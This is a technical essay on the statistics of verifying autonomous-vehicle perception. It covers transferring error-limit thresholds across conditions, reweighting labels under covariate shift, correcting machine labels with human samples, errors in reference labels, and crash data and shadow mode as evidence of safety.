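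This objection is decisive if a manufacturer presents the list as proof that its detector meets an error limit, but it matters much less if the manufacturer uses the list to decide what to label. Suppose low sun occurs in 2% of recorded scenes and the manufacturer wants 299 independent low-sun scenes, the minimum for an error limit of 1%. It would have to label about 15,000 randomly chosen scenes to get them, but only 299 if it used the clock and the car's heading to find low-sun scenes.

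## Carrying a performance target into a new condition

A manufacturer that has labelled 299 low-sun scenes may have no labelled scenes in rain. Labelling scenes for every condition on the list is expensive, so it would help if evidence from one condition also counted in another. For example, if a detector stays within its error limit on labelled dry-weather recordings, is that evidence that it will also do so on wet roads?

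Patel and Jung tested this with lidar detectors that find cars. Their software discards uncertain detections before they reach the planner. They chose the cut-off using labels from one condition, then used labels from a second condition to check whether the limit still held with the same cut-off.

### Discarding uncertain detections

Each detector is an ensemble of four networks trained from different random seeds. The networks use PointPillars, a common design for finding objects in lidar data. A box becomes a detection only if at least three of the four networks produce it. Patel and Jung measure each detection's uncertainty in two ways. The *spatial indicator* is one minus the average overlap between the networks' boxes, so an average overlap of 0.8 gives 0.2. The *existence indicator* is one minus the networks' average confidence, counting a network with no box as zero, so confidences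 of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 give 0.4.

The software accepts detections whose uncertainty is at or below a threshold and rejects the rest. The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. A frame with five accepted detections, one of them wrong, scores 20%, and a frame with no accepted detections scores zero.

A threshold that rejects nearly all detections can meet any limit, because empty frames score zero. Patel and Jung therefore also report *retention*, the share of correct detections that the threshold accepts. Each correct detection it rejects is a real car missing from the planner's input.

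### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a way to choose such a threshold with a statistical guarantee. For this detector it works as follows:

1. List the candidate thresholds, strictest first, without looking at the labels that will test them.
2. For the first candidate, calculate how likely such a good result would be if the true share of wrong detections were at the limit.
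3. If this probability is at most 5%, the candidate passes. Move on to the next, more permissive one.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last candidate that passed.

Suppose the limit is 1% and there are 500 independent units, each of which either contains an error or does not. A threshold of 0.05 lets through errors in none of the units, 0.10 in one and 0.15 in two. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing that few or fewer units with errors would be 0.7% for the first threshold, 4.0% for the second and 12.3% for the third. The last chance is too high for 0.15 to pass, so the team uses 0.10. Patel and Jung use a more cautious formula, because the share of wrong detections in a frame can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

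Trying many thresholds normally raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this because the procedure can select a threshold that breaks the limit only if the strictest such threshold passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled units are independent draws from the conditions in which the car will use the threshold. Labels from dry roads therefore give a guarantee only for dry roads.

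### Applicable, not applicable or not determined

To find out whether the limit also holds in rain, Patel and Jung apply the dry-weather threshold to labelled rain data and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. They call the result *applicable* if the whole interval is within the limit, *not applicable* if the whole interval is above it, and *not determined* if the limit falls inside the interval. With a limit of 1%, the outcomes look like this:

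| Outcome | Example interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 0.2% to 0.8% | Use the threshold in rain, if missed objects are also within their own limit |
| Not applicable | 1.5% to 4% | Choose a new threshold, add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle or exclude rain from the operational design domain |
| Not determined | 0.4% to 2.1% | Record more independent data and treat rain as unverified |

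There may also be no threshold to carry over, because even the strictest candidate failed in dry weather.

If the units are independent, the probability of wrongly concluding "applicable" is at most 2.5%, and the same is true for "not applicable". By the zero-failure bound, an "applicable" outcome at a 1% limit then requires at least 368 error-free units, compared with 299 for selecting a threshold at a 5% error probability. The 2.5% applies to each outcome separately, so a safety case that relies on ten "applicable" outcomes would need at least 597 error-free units for each to keep the overall probability of a wrong one at or below 2.5%.

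### Frames and recorded sequences give different answers

Patel and Jung used KITTI and nuScenes and examined three changes of condition, each in both directions:

- **Distance**, on both datasets. The boundary between near and far was the median distance of the detections, about 35 metres on KITTI and 21 on nuScenes.
- **Weather**, on nuScenes. A scene counted as rain if its written description contained the word "rain", and night scenes were left out.
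- **Dataset**, as a control. The sensor, the location and the trained detector all change at once.

With two indicators, this makes 16 transfers. Patel and Jung tested them at limits of 1%, 5% and 10% on five random divisions of the recordings, which gave 240 results. They also wanted to test limits of 0.1% and 0.01%, but had too little data to select a threshold for either.

Counted in frames, 168 of the 240 results were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, only the spatial threshold carried from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five divisions, and two transfers between distances failed on some. At the 10% limit, thresholds carried into far distance and into rain failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one indicator, while those carried in the opposite direction always passed.

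Only 5 of the 240 results were decided when recorded sequences were the unit of counting, and all 5 were "applicable" at the 10% limit. Sequences are a safer unit than frames, because neighbouring frames are not independent, but the rain test sets contained only 9 to 12 sequences. Even 12 sequences without an error would establish only that the share of wrong detections is below about 26%.

The failures counted in frames are still worth taking seriously. The most consistent ones reappeared when Patel and Jung split the data without breaking up sequences, though they still counted frames. A few unusual rain scenes could have caused the rain result, so it is a reason to collect more rain data but doesn't prove that the threshold fails in rain.

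Even the thresholds that met the 1% limit in the new condition retained at most 29% of correct detections. Thresholds selected in those same conditions had a median retention of at most 33%, so the transfer was not the main cause of the low retention. These detectors' uncertainty values do not separate correct from incorrect detections well enough for such a strict limit.

Retention also leaves out the cars that fewer than three networks found. The nuScenes detections matched only 40% of the labelled cars, which include distant and hidden ones. If that figure held in every condition, a retention of 29% would leave the planner with about 12% of the labelled cars.

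In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for question-answering software that can decline to answer. A guarantee about its answers can be useless if the software answers almost nothing, so they also require it to answer a minimum share of questions. A perception target needs a similar minimum for retention.

Patel and Jung's figures apply to one network design, one method of measuring uncertainty and one class of object. They trained the nuScenes networks for only about half the planned number of passes through the data. A better detector could retain far more, but testing it would take the same amount of data.

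### Better separation, more wrong detections

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, or AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

The AUROC is a poor guide to whether a threshold will still work. In each of these four transfers, the threshold exceeded the 10% limit in the new condition:

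| Transfer | Indicator | AUROC | Wrong share before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Spatial | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Spatial | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Spatial | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

The AUROC indicated a problem only for distance. It rose sharply from nuScenes to KITTI, but the KITTI detector's uncertainty values were lower overall. The median for correct detections fell from 0.23 to 0.12, so the old threshold was too permissive. It accepted about 25% of the wrong detections on KITTI, compared with 8% on nuScenes.

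In rain, the uncertainty values barely changed and the AUROC rose slightly, yet the average share of accepted detections that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%. The hypothetical counts below show how this can happen. In both kinds of weather, the threshold accepts 70% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones.

| Per 1,000 detections | Clear | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 670 | 580 |
| Wrong | 330 | 420 |
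| Correct and accepted | 469 | 406 |
| Wrong and accepted | 66 | 84 |
| Wrong share of accepted | 66 / 535 = 12.3% | 84 / 490 = 17.1% |

The threshold works equally well in both columns, but more wrong detections reach it in rain. The AUROC doesn't reflect this because it compares one wrong detection with one correct one, however many there are of each. To keep the share at 12.3% in rain, the threshold would have to let through only 57 wrong detections instead of 84.

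These counts match the actual shares of wrong detections when Patel and Jung pooled all accepted detections, 12% in clear weather and 17% in rain. The average over frames was lower in clear weather, at 9%, because it also depends on which frames contain the errors. Suppose two frames have 17 and 8 accepted detections, and all three wrong ones are in the fuller frame. The pooled share is 12%, but the average of the two frames' shares is 9%. If one of the three errors were in the emptier frame instead, the pooled share would stay the same and the average would rise to 12%.

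Rain may not have caused either change. The rain scenes also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, and their descriptions do not distinguish falling rain from a wet road.

### What can the team learn without rain labels?

The uncertainty values require no labels, so a team can apply its threshold to any amount of unlabelled rain data and count the accepted detections. In the example, the count falls from 535 to 490 per thousand, which shows that something has changed.

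The count does not show what has changed. If the threshold still accepts 70% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones, then 490 acceptances imply that 42% of all detections are wrong, as are 17.1% of the accepted ones. But perhaps only 33% of all detections are wrong, as before, and rain has made the networks less certain about real cars. The threshold would then accept 424 correct detections and 66 wrong ones, again 490 in total, and 13.5% of the accepted detections would be wrong. Patel and Jung plan to study whether monitoring the uncertainty values can at least warn of changes like those they found.

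A guarantee for rain therefore needs labels from rain. Testing the old threshold in rain takes at least 368 independent labelled units, while selecting a new one takes at least 299, so keeping the old threshold does not reduce the number of labels needed. It does let the car use the same threshold in all weather, without having to recognise rain.

A team can also look for one threshold that passes the selection in both conditions, with the 5% error probability divided between them. A threshold that meets the limit in clear weather and in rain separately also meets it for any mix of the two, so the manufacturer does not need to know how often it rains. The drawback is lower retention in the easier condition.

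### Reweighting the old labels

The main way to avoid labels from the new condition is to reweight the old ones, as in the earlier example of a car that drives more at dusk. In general, each old example with input x gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x in the new condition / probability of x in the old condition.

Averaging the weighted errors then estimates the error rate in the new condition. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) builds these weights into Learn then Test. In tests on synthetic fraud data and on image classification, the method was less conservative than earlier methods that discard some of the old examples.

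This still assumes covariate shift, which means that the relation between input and label stays the same, and that every kind of new input appears in the old data. The team also has to know the weights or estimate them well.

Estimating the weights requires no labels. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the two sets are equally large and the classifier gives an input an 80% probability of being new, the input's weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4.

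The test used 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections and prediction intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The intervals contained it 90.2% of the time on similar data but only 82.2% after a shift in the inputs. Exact weights raised this to 90.8%, and estimated weights raised it to 91.0%. The method worked well here, but there were only five input variables, and the researchers had created the shift by resampling the data, so the method's premise was certain to hold.

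Uneven weights also reduce the amount of evidence. A common rule of thumb puts the effective number of examples at

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 labelled scenes have heavy traffic, but half of the scenes in the new condition do. Each heavy-traffic scene then gets a weight of 10, and each of the others gets about 0.53. With these weights, the 1,000 scenes have an effective sample size of about 190, which is less than the 299 needed for a 1% limit.

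*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) shows that the loss of effective sample size can be smaller than a worst-case calculation suggests. In one example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the old data to 1% of the new, so its members get a weight of about 21. Under a worst-case bound, the effective sample size is 21 times smaller than the old dataset. Under Pournaderi's bound, with an error limit of 5%, it is only about five times smaller, because the subgroup is too small to account for most of the permitted errors. At a limit of 1% this advantage disappears, because the subgroup alone could account for all of them.

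### Does the premise hold in rain?

*Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) gives a change of weather as an example of covariate shift for autonomous vehicles. Whether a change of weather is covariate shift depends on what counts as the input.

Covariate shift is a plausible assumption if the input is the full lidar recording, because two identical recordings should be equally likely to contain a car, whatever the weather. But heavy rain produces recordings unlike anything in the dry data, and no weight can make up for missing examples. The weights are also hard to estimate. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that in high dimensions the weights have to reflect every change in the input, including changes irrelevant to the answer. Joshi and colleagues avoid estimating the weights directly, but they still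 assume covariate shift.

If the input is only the uncertainty value, the two conditions overlap well and the weights are easy to estimate, but the premise probably fails. In the table of counts, 12.3% of accepted detections are wrong in clear weather and 17.1% in rain. Reweighting by whether the threshold accepts a detection would change the proportions of accepted and rejected detections but leave the estimated error rate among accepted ones at 12.3%. Patel and Jung's rain data look more like this case, since more detections are wrong but the uncertainty values for right and wrong detections are nearly unchanged.

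A richer summary, such as one that combines distance, number of lidar points and uncertainty, might satisfy the premise better, but the team would need labels for data collected in rain to check this.

Liu and colleagues prove that if only the maximum of the weights is known, no procedure can reliably certify both an error limit and a minimum share of answers for every possible covariate shift, however much data it has. Further assumptions about the shift make certification possible, but in 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with exact weights and only 8 with estimated ones. None of these certificates was wrong. The method certified nothing on a real shift, from questions about one collection of texts to questions about news articles.

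### Missed objects need their own target

Patel and Jung's target limits only wrong detections, and they warn that a missed object can be more dangerous. A stricter threshold removes wrong detections but also discards more detections of real cars. They therefore call for a second target, tested under the same conditions, that sets a minimum share of labelled cars whose detections must reach the planner.

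A performance target set in one condition may not carry over to another. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set a camera detector's confidence threshold so that it would miss at most 20% of objects on clear days. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. With labelled night images, they could choose thresholds that brought the miss rate back within 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false detections per image.

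A planner could hardly use such output, and a strict limit on wrong detections would rule it out. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Even at the lowest threshold Taylor and colleagues allowed, 11% to 18% of objects had no matching box, so meeting a stricter limit on missed objects would require a better detector.

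## Machine-made labels checked against a small human-labelled sample

Every new condition needs its own labels, and people label slowly. Ranasinghe and Patel (2026), in *Annotator-Free Object Detection via Foundation Model Collaboration*, put the time at 5 to 30 minutes per image for complex datasets. Software can label a whole fleet's recordings much faster. A team can then have people label a small random sample and use it to correct the estimate of the perception system's error rate based on the machine labels.

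### Where machine labels come from

An offline model doesn't have to run in real time, so it can be larger and slower than the detector in the car. If a van hides a pedestrian for a second, the model can use the frames before and after to work out where she was.

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) compared machine-made labels with those of three experienced annotators, who re-labelled the vehicles in five sequences from Waymo's public dataset. Measured against the dataset's published labels, the machine scored about 1 point below the average annotator. *DetZero* (2023) later scored higher than the average annotator on the same sequences. The test may have favoured the machine because, according to *DetZero*, the annotators worked from single frames, while its own model used long sequences.

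Machine-made labels can also come from a better view of the scene. A test car can carry a more precise lidar than customers' cars do, and software can label the scene from its data. *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses aerial views to label data from a lidar on the ground. *FogDrive* (2026) uses lidar to label camera images in a driving simulator, where the position of every vehicle is known. These labels included 98% of the vehicles that covered at least 400 pixels, but only 79% of those that covered at least 50.

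General vision models, trained on huge collections of images and text, can name objects in images from almost any setting. *Improving 3D Labeling in Self-Driving by Inferring Vehicle Information* (2026) uses them to estimate a vehicle's dimensions when the sensors recorded little of it. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), detectors trained on machine labels were competitive with those trained on human labels, and the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of labels.

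### Why machine labels repeat a detector's mistakes

Labels can be good enough to train a detector but too poor to test it. *DetZero*'s labels contained fewer pedestrians than the human labels did, particularly in hard cases far away. A detector trained on them may learn to ignore distant pedestrians. Testing it against labels from the same source would count no error when both the detector and the labels miss a pedestrian.

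The offline model and the detector can make correlated errors even without shared training labels. They often work from the same recordings, and a pedestrian who barely shows up in those recordings is hard for both to detect. A drone or an extra sensor probably helps more than a larger offline model, because it adds information that the car never recorded.

Reviewing all the machine labels by hand would take too long. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that the review is slow because the errors are unpredictable.

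### Correcting the machine's count

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed from an older technique in survey sampling, needs human labels for only a random sample:

estimated error rate = machine's rate on all frames + (human rate − machine's rate on the sample).

Suppose a detector processes 100,000 frames. Comparing its output with machine labels gives a verdict of "error" or "no error" for each frame, and 2.0% of the verdicts are "error". Annotators then label 1,000 randomly chosen frames, which gives a second verdict for each of those:

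| Verdicts on 1,000 frames | Machine: error | Machine: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: error | 19 | 12 | 31 |
| Human: no error | 3 | 966 | 969 |
| Total | 22 | 978 | 1,000 |

The machine labels missed 12 errors and falsely indicated 3, so they undercounted by 9 in 1,000. Correcting for this gives an estimate of 2.0% + (3.1% − 2.2%) = 2.9%.

The human labels gave an error rate of 3.1% for the sample. The machine found errors in 2.2% of the sample but only 2.0% of all frames, so the sample was slightly harder than average. The method lowers the human rate to allow for this.

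The uncertainty comes from both sets of frames, which the calculation treats as independent:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / 1,000 + variance of the machine verdicts / 100,000).

The differences are +1 in 12 frames, −1 in 3 and 0 in the rest, so their variance is 0.015 − 0.009², or 0.0149. The variance of the machine verdicts is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. The standard error is therefore 0.39 percentage points.

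| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels alone | 2.0% | 0.04 points | 1.9% to 2.1% |
| Human sample alone | 3.1% | 0.55 points | 2.0% to 4.2% |
| Both combined | 2.9% | 0.39 points | 2.1% to 3.7% |

The first row has by far the narrowest interval but is the least trustworthy. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that treating predictions as the truth can produce a narrow interval centred on the wrong value.

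It would take about 2,000 human-labelled frames to match the combined precision without machine labels, so the machine labels halve the human work. Adding more machine labels would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.39 points with a million machine-labelled frames, because nearly all of it comes from the 1,000 differences.

Poor machine labels can make the estimate less precise than using the human sample alone. If the verdicts had differed in 41 frames instead of 15, with the same totals of 31 and 22, the standard error would have been 0.64 points. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the machine labels according to how well they predict the human ones. Here the best weight is about 0.25, which reduces the standard error to 0.54 points, slightly lower than with the human sample alone.

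A safety case usually needs the share of pedestrians missed, but with only a small human-labelled sample, the total number of pedestrians is uncertain too. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to such rates. It also covers covariate shift between the labelled and unlabelled data. The approach was tested on simulated data and wine ratings.

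### What the correction assumes

The method's main advantage is that it requires no assumptions about the quality of the machine labels, but it does require strong assumptions about the human-labelled sample.

The human-labelled sample must be drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers. Suppose half of the 100,000 frames are from daytime, where the machine undercounts errors by 0.2 percentage points, and half are from dusk, where it undercounts by 1.6. A sample taken only in daytime would correct the machine's estimate from 2.0% to 2.2%, instead of 2.9%. Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *proxymate*, a software package from Meta, warn that correcting with an unrepresentative sample can leave a bias in place or even amplify it. They recommend comparing the sample with the full population first. For driving data, a team could compare the time of day, speed and type of road,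 but could not check for differences that nobody recorded.

The frames must also be independent. If the 1,000 frames were 100 clips of ten nearly identical frames each, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. Choosing frames at random from the whole fleet avoids most of this, while labelling every frame of a few drives makes it worse.

The labelling model must not have trained on the human sample, or it will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports simulations in which a tenth of the data had labels. Without a safeguard against this problem, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 87% of the time. Cross-fitting, which trains the model on one part of the labels and corrects it with another, raised this to about 94%.

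Finally, the human labels have to be right, so the annotators should not see the machine's answer first. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to classify objects with and without a suggested class. For kitchen objects, suggesting a class raised its share of the answers by about 17 percentage points. They found little or no effect on KITTI's street scenes, but hiding the machine's answer is still an easy precaution.

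### Errors of one in 10,000

Now suppose the detector makes an error in one frame in 10,000. The 100,000 frames contain ten errors, and the machine labels reveal two of them. A random sample of 1,000 frames has a 90% chance of containing none of the ten. If it contains none, the human and machine verdicts agree on every frame in the sample, and the correction is zero.

The formula would give an error rate of 2 in 100,000, with a 95% interval whose upper limit is about 5 in 100,000. The true rate is twice that upper limit. The formula fails because it estimates the variance from the differences in the sample, and this sample has none.

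By the zero-failure bound, 1,000 frames without a difference show only that the machine labels hide errors in fewer than 0.3% of frames, which is 30 times the target of one in 10,000. Showing that the rate is below the target takes about 30,000 human-labelled frames, as many as testing the detector without any machine labels. Prediction-powered inference is therefore useful for measuring error rates of a few per cent and for comparing conditions or software versions, but it does not reduce the human labelling needed to prove that a detector meets a strict target.

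### Choosing which frames to label

If errors are rare, labelling frames at random seems wasteful. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) gives frames that probably contain an error a higher chance of selection, then weights each labelled frame to correct for the uneven selection.

A simplified version has two groups. A second model, the chooser, marks 5,000 of the 100,000 frames as suspicious. Annotators label 500 of these and 500 of the other 95,000, so each labelled suspicious frame represents 10 frames and each ordinary one represents 190. They find 195 errors in the suspicious frames and 5 in the ordinary ones. A plain average would give an error rate of 20%. The weighted estimate is

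(195 × 10 + 5 × 190) / 100,000 = 2.9%.

Its standard error is 0.44 points, compared with 0.53 for 1,000 frames chosen at random. Kossen and colleagues' full method updates the selection chances after each label. On simpler image datasets, it needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for the same precision, and on a harder one, about half as many.

The risk is missing errors in the ordinary frames. Suppose the team trusts its chooser and so labels 950 suspicious frames but only 50 ordinary ones. About 1% of the ordinary frames contain an error, perhaps a person in a dark coat whom the chooser also missed. The 50 labelled frames have a 60% chance of containing none of these errors, in which case the estimate is about 1.95%, with an interval of less than 0.2 points either way. If they contain one, that frame represents 1,900 others and the estimate rises to about 3.9%. The method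 is right on average, but no single estimate would be close to the true rate of 2.9%.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in card-fraud data. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the initial model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, three methods that used a model to guide the selection produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for random selection. Wu and colleagues suspect that the guided methods often failed to select the frauds that the model had confidently misjudged, which made both the estimate and its apparent uncertainty too small.

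The detector under test is particularly unsuitable for selecting which images to label, because comparing its predictions with themselves cannot reveal its mistakes. When Kossen and colleagues used one image classifier's own uncertainty to select images, the results were worse than with random selection. A random forest, a much simpler model, gave the best results for that classifier, apparently because it made different mistakes. They also set a minimum selection chance for every item, which limits the weight of any one label.

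*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines guided selection with machine labels. On two image datasets, ordinary active testing did worse than random selection, probably because the selection method predicted the errors poorly. The combined method did better than random selection in nearly every version tested. A careful team could use it for moderate error rates, while reserving a good share of its human labels for frames that look unremarkable.

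### How many objects do human labels miss?

Penquitt and colleagues also re-annotated four widely used datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes, which contain street scenes. Several people in turn marked every object they could find, and at least 11 people then judged what each object was.

Experts who checked a sample of images found that the original labels lacked 41.5% of the visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure overstates the errors because it includes regions that the dataset deliberately leaves unlabelled. Missing objects that were at least 40 pixels high and that annotators clearly recognised amounted to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. These figures are still hundreds of times an error limit of one in 10,000.

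The new labels are better but still omit 11.6% of visible objects in KITTI and 3.8% in Cityscapes. Restricting the task makes the labels more complete. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) re-validated only KITTI pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall, and estimates that about 0.5% are still missing. It also found that cheaper labelling strategies can introduce new errors.

Software can help find gaps in the labels, but not reliably. The best method that Penquitt and colleagues tested ranks a detector's unmatched boxes by confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, it found 44% of the label errors, and 28% of its alerts were correct.

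### What a wrong reference does to an error rate

Suppose a street contains 1,000 pedestrians, and the labels omit 100 who are small or half hidden. Detector A finds 870 of the 900 labelled pedestrians and 40 of the 100 unlabelled ones. Detector B finds the same 870 but only 5 of the unlabelled ones.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True miss rate | 9.0% | 12.5% |
| Measured miss rate | 3.3% | 3.3% |
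| Real pedestrians counted as false detections | 40 | 5 |

The missing labels hide most of the misses and cause correct detections to be counted as errors, so Detector B gets the better score even though it is worse. A detector trained on labels with the same gaps will tend to resemble B.

Something similar seems to have happened with KITTI. The table gives the average precision that Penquitt and colleagues measured for five detectors, three of which were trained on each dataset's original labels.

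| Detector | Trained on the dataset | KITTI, original labels | KITTI, new labels | Cityscapes, original labels | Cityscapes, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 | 42.5 |
| YOLOv8-L | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 | 35.9 | 41.0 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | No | 19.9 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 30.4 |

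Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings stay largely stable across the four datasets, but on KITTI the new labels move Grounding DINO from fourth place to first. The three trained detectors had presumably learned to ignore the kinds of objects that KITTI's annotators left out. Part of their fall reflects KITTI's labelling rules rather than mistakes, but a car still has to avoid pedestrians in regions the rules exclude.

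Labels can also include an object that is not there, and a detector that correctly reports nothing is then counted as missing it. Errors in the reference labels can raise or lower a measured rate, depending on whether the detector makes the same errors. Prediction-powered inference corrects such errors in the machine labels, but any error in the human-labelled sample carries over into the result.

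### Detectors trained without annotators

Ranasinghe and Patel's system trains a detector without human labels for its training images. One general model outlines everything in an image, another lists the objects in the scene, and a third matches the names to the outlines. The detector trains on these labels, and its output helps improve them for a second round.

The detector reached an average precision of 60.8 on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, compared with 52.2 for the next-best system in the comparison. The 60.8 figure is hard to reconcile with a separate test in the same paper, where a detector trained without annotators scored only 49 to 56 on a subset of COCO's classes, even with an easier matching rule.

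The system still depends on people indirectly, because the general models were trained on human-curated data. Ranasinghe and Patel acknowledge that when those models mislabel an unclear or half-hidden object, the mistake ends up in the training labels. In simulated outdoor scenes, the detector scored only 32.8 on familiar classes such as cars, buses and bicycles, again under the easier rule.

They could measure that drop because the simulator supplied the correct labels. For real streets, a team that trains a model without human annotators still needs people to label test data, preferably people who have not seen the machine's labels.

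## Driving outcomes as evidence about perception

Even when software does most of the labelling, people still have to check a sample. A manufacturer could try to avoid labels altogether by counting how often its cars crash, nearly crash, brake hard or need a driver to take over. A safety case is ultimately about harm, and people can recognise a collision without defining a correct bounding box.

### From few crashes to few missed pedestrians

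Inferring good perception from few bad outcomes takes four premises:

1. The manufacturer learns of every outcome it wants to count.
2. Perception errors usually lead to one of those outcomes.
3. The cars have driven far enough for a low count to mean something.
4. The cars will keep the same software and drive in the same conditions.

Crashes are the easiest outcome to record because an impact sensor works whether or not the detector does, although even Tesla had trouble identifying all the relevant crashes in its own data. Near misses are harder to record because software typically finds them by calculating the time left until a collision with each detected object. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the car passes 30 centimetres from her, the log contains no record of her or of the near miss.

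Hard braking is ambiguous evidence about perception. The car may have detected a pedestrian late, braked for one who was not there, or responded well to a child running into the road. The car also does not brake for a pedestrian it never detects, so the number of hard-braking events can fall when the detector starts missing more people.

The premise that errors lead to bad outcomes is the weakest. Tracking software fills in a pedestrian who disappears for a few frames, a cautious planner slows down beside parked vans anyway, and people jump back onto the kerb. For a pedestrian who steps out in front of the car, the chance of a collision caused by a miss is

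P(missed) × P(car does not slow down anyway) × P(pedestrian cannot get clear),

where each probability is conditional on the earlier events. Suppose the values are 0.1%, 50% and 20% for one car, and 1%, 10% and 10% for another that drives more slowly. Both cars have one such collision per 10,000 pedestrians, but the second car's detector misses ten times as many people.

A careful human driver can hide even more perception errors. If a detector misses 100 pedestrians and an attentive driver corrects for 98 of the misses, two dangerous situations remain. If a better detector misses only ten but a distracted driver corrects for half of them, five remain.

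Driving outcomes put an upper limit on the number of perception errors that caused collisions. If a fleet has seven collisions with pedestrians, missed detections caused at most seven of them. But the detector may have missed 70 or even 70,000 other pedestrians without a collision.

### Shadow mode and safety performance indicators

Manufacturers can look for problems before they cause a crash. In *shadow mode*, software runs in a car and records what it would have done, without controlling the car. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim.

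For example, a manufacturer may claim that its car detects visible pedestrians at least 40 metres away. The indicator could be the share of pedestrians whom the car first detects within 20 metres even though nothing blocked its view, with a threshold of one in 1,000. Late detections are much more common than collisions, so this indicator would respond sooner than a count of collisions. It would not count pedestrians whom the car never detected.

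Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), all employees of the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, show what shadow mode can reveal. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* describes the company's automatic emergency braking system.

The model decides when to brake. Training began with about 10,000 human-labelled events, divided into roughly a million short windows of driving. A "teacher" model then labelled up to a billion more windows for a "student" model to learn from. Training adjusted the teacher according to how well the student did on the human-labelled events. A simple rule rejected confident "brake" labels when a collision was more than ten seconds away.

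With 100 million unlabelled windows, the model scored 67.8 in simulated accidents, compared with 47.5 for Li Auto's existing rule-based system. A score of 100 would mean avoiding every collision. The model also did slightly less unnecessary braking.

The model ran in shadow mode for its first 10 million kilometres on the road. Experts reviewed every time it would have braked and found more than 100 justified activations for each false one. Li Auto then let it brake in hundreds of thousands of vehicles, which drove over a billion kilometres in six months. Wang and colleagues report that these vehicles drove 35% farther per accident than with the rule-based system, which is equivalent to about 26% fewer accidents per kilometre.

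This is good but not conclusive evidence that the vehicles became safer. The accident counts come from users' reports and impact sensors, and the company published only the relative change. Wang and colleagues do not describe matching the two groups of vehicles by driver, road or season.

The result is weak evidence about the detector. The model's inputs are the positions and movements of objects the car is already tracking, so they omit any pedestrian the detector misses. The shadow-mode review covered only activations, so its ratio of 100 to 1, like the precision of a model assertion, leaves out the emergencies the system missed. Reviewers could find some of these by also checking moments when the driver braked hard and the model did not respond.

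Wang and colleagues changed how the vehicle decides to brake and describe no change to the detector. If the detector did stay the same, accidents fell by about a quarter with no improvement in perception. Accident rates can therefore measure perception errors only if the rest of the vehicle stays the same.

### How prior knowledge changes the miles needed

Human driving in the United States resulted in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. An automated vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence, using the zero-failure bound, that it is at least as safe.

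Manufacturers know something about their vehicles before the road test, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use that knowledge. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a *prior distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate before the test. Nobody has enough evidence to specify one in such detail, and when deaths are rare or absent, the invented details strongly affect the result.

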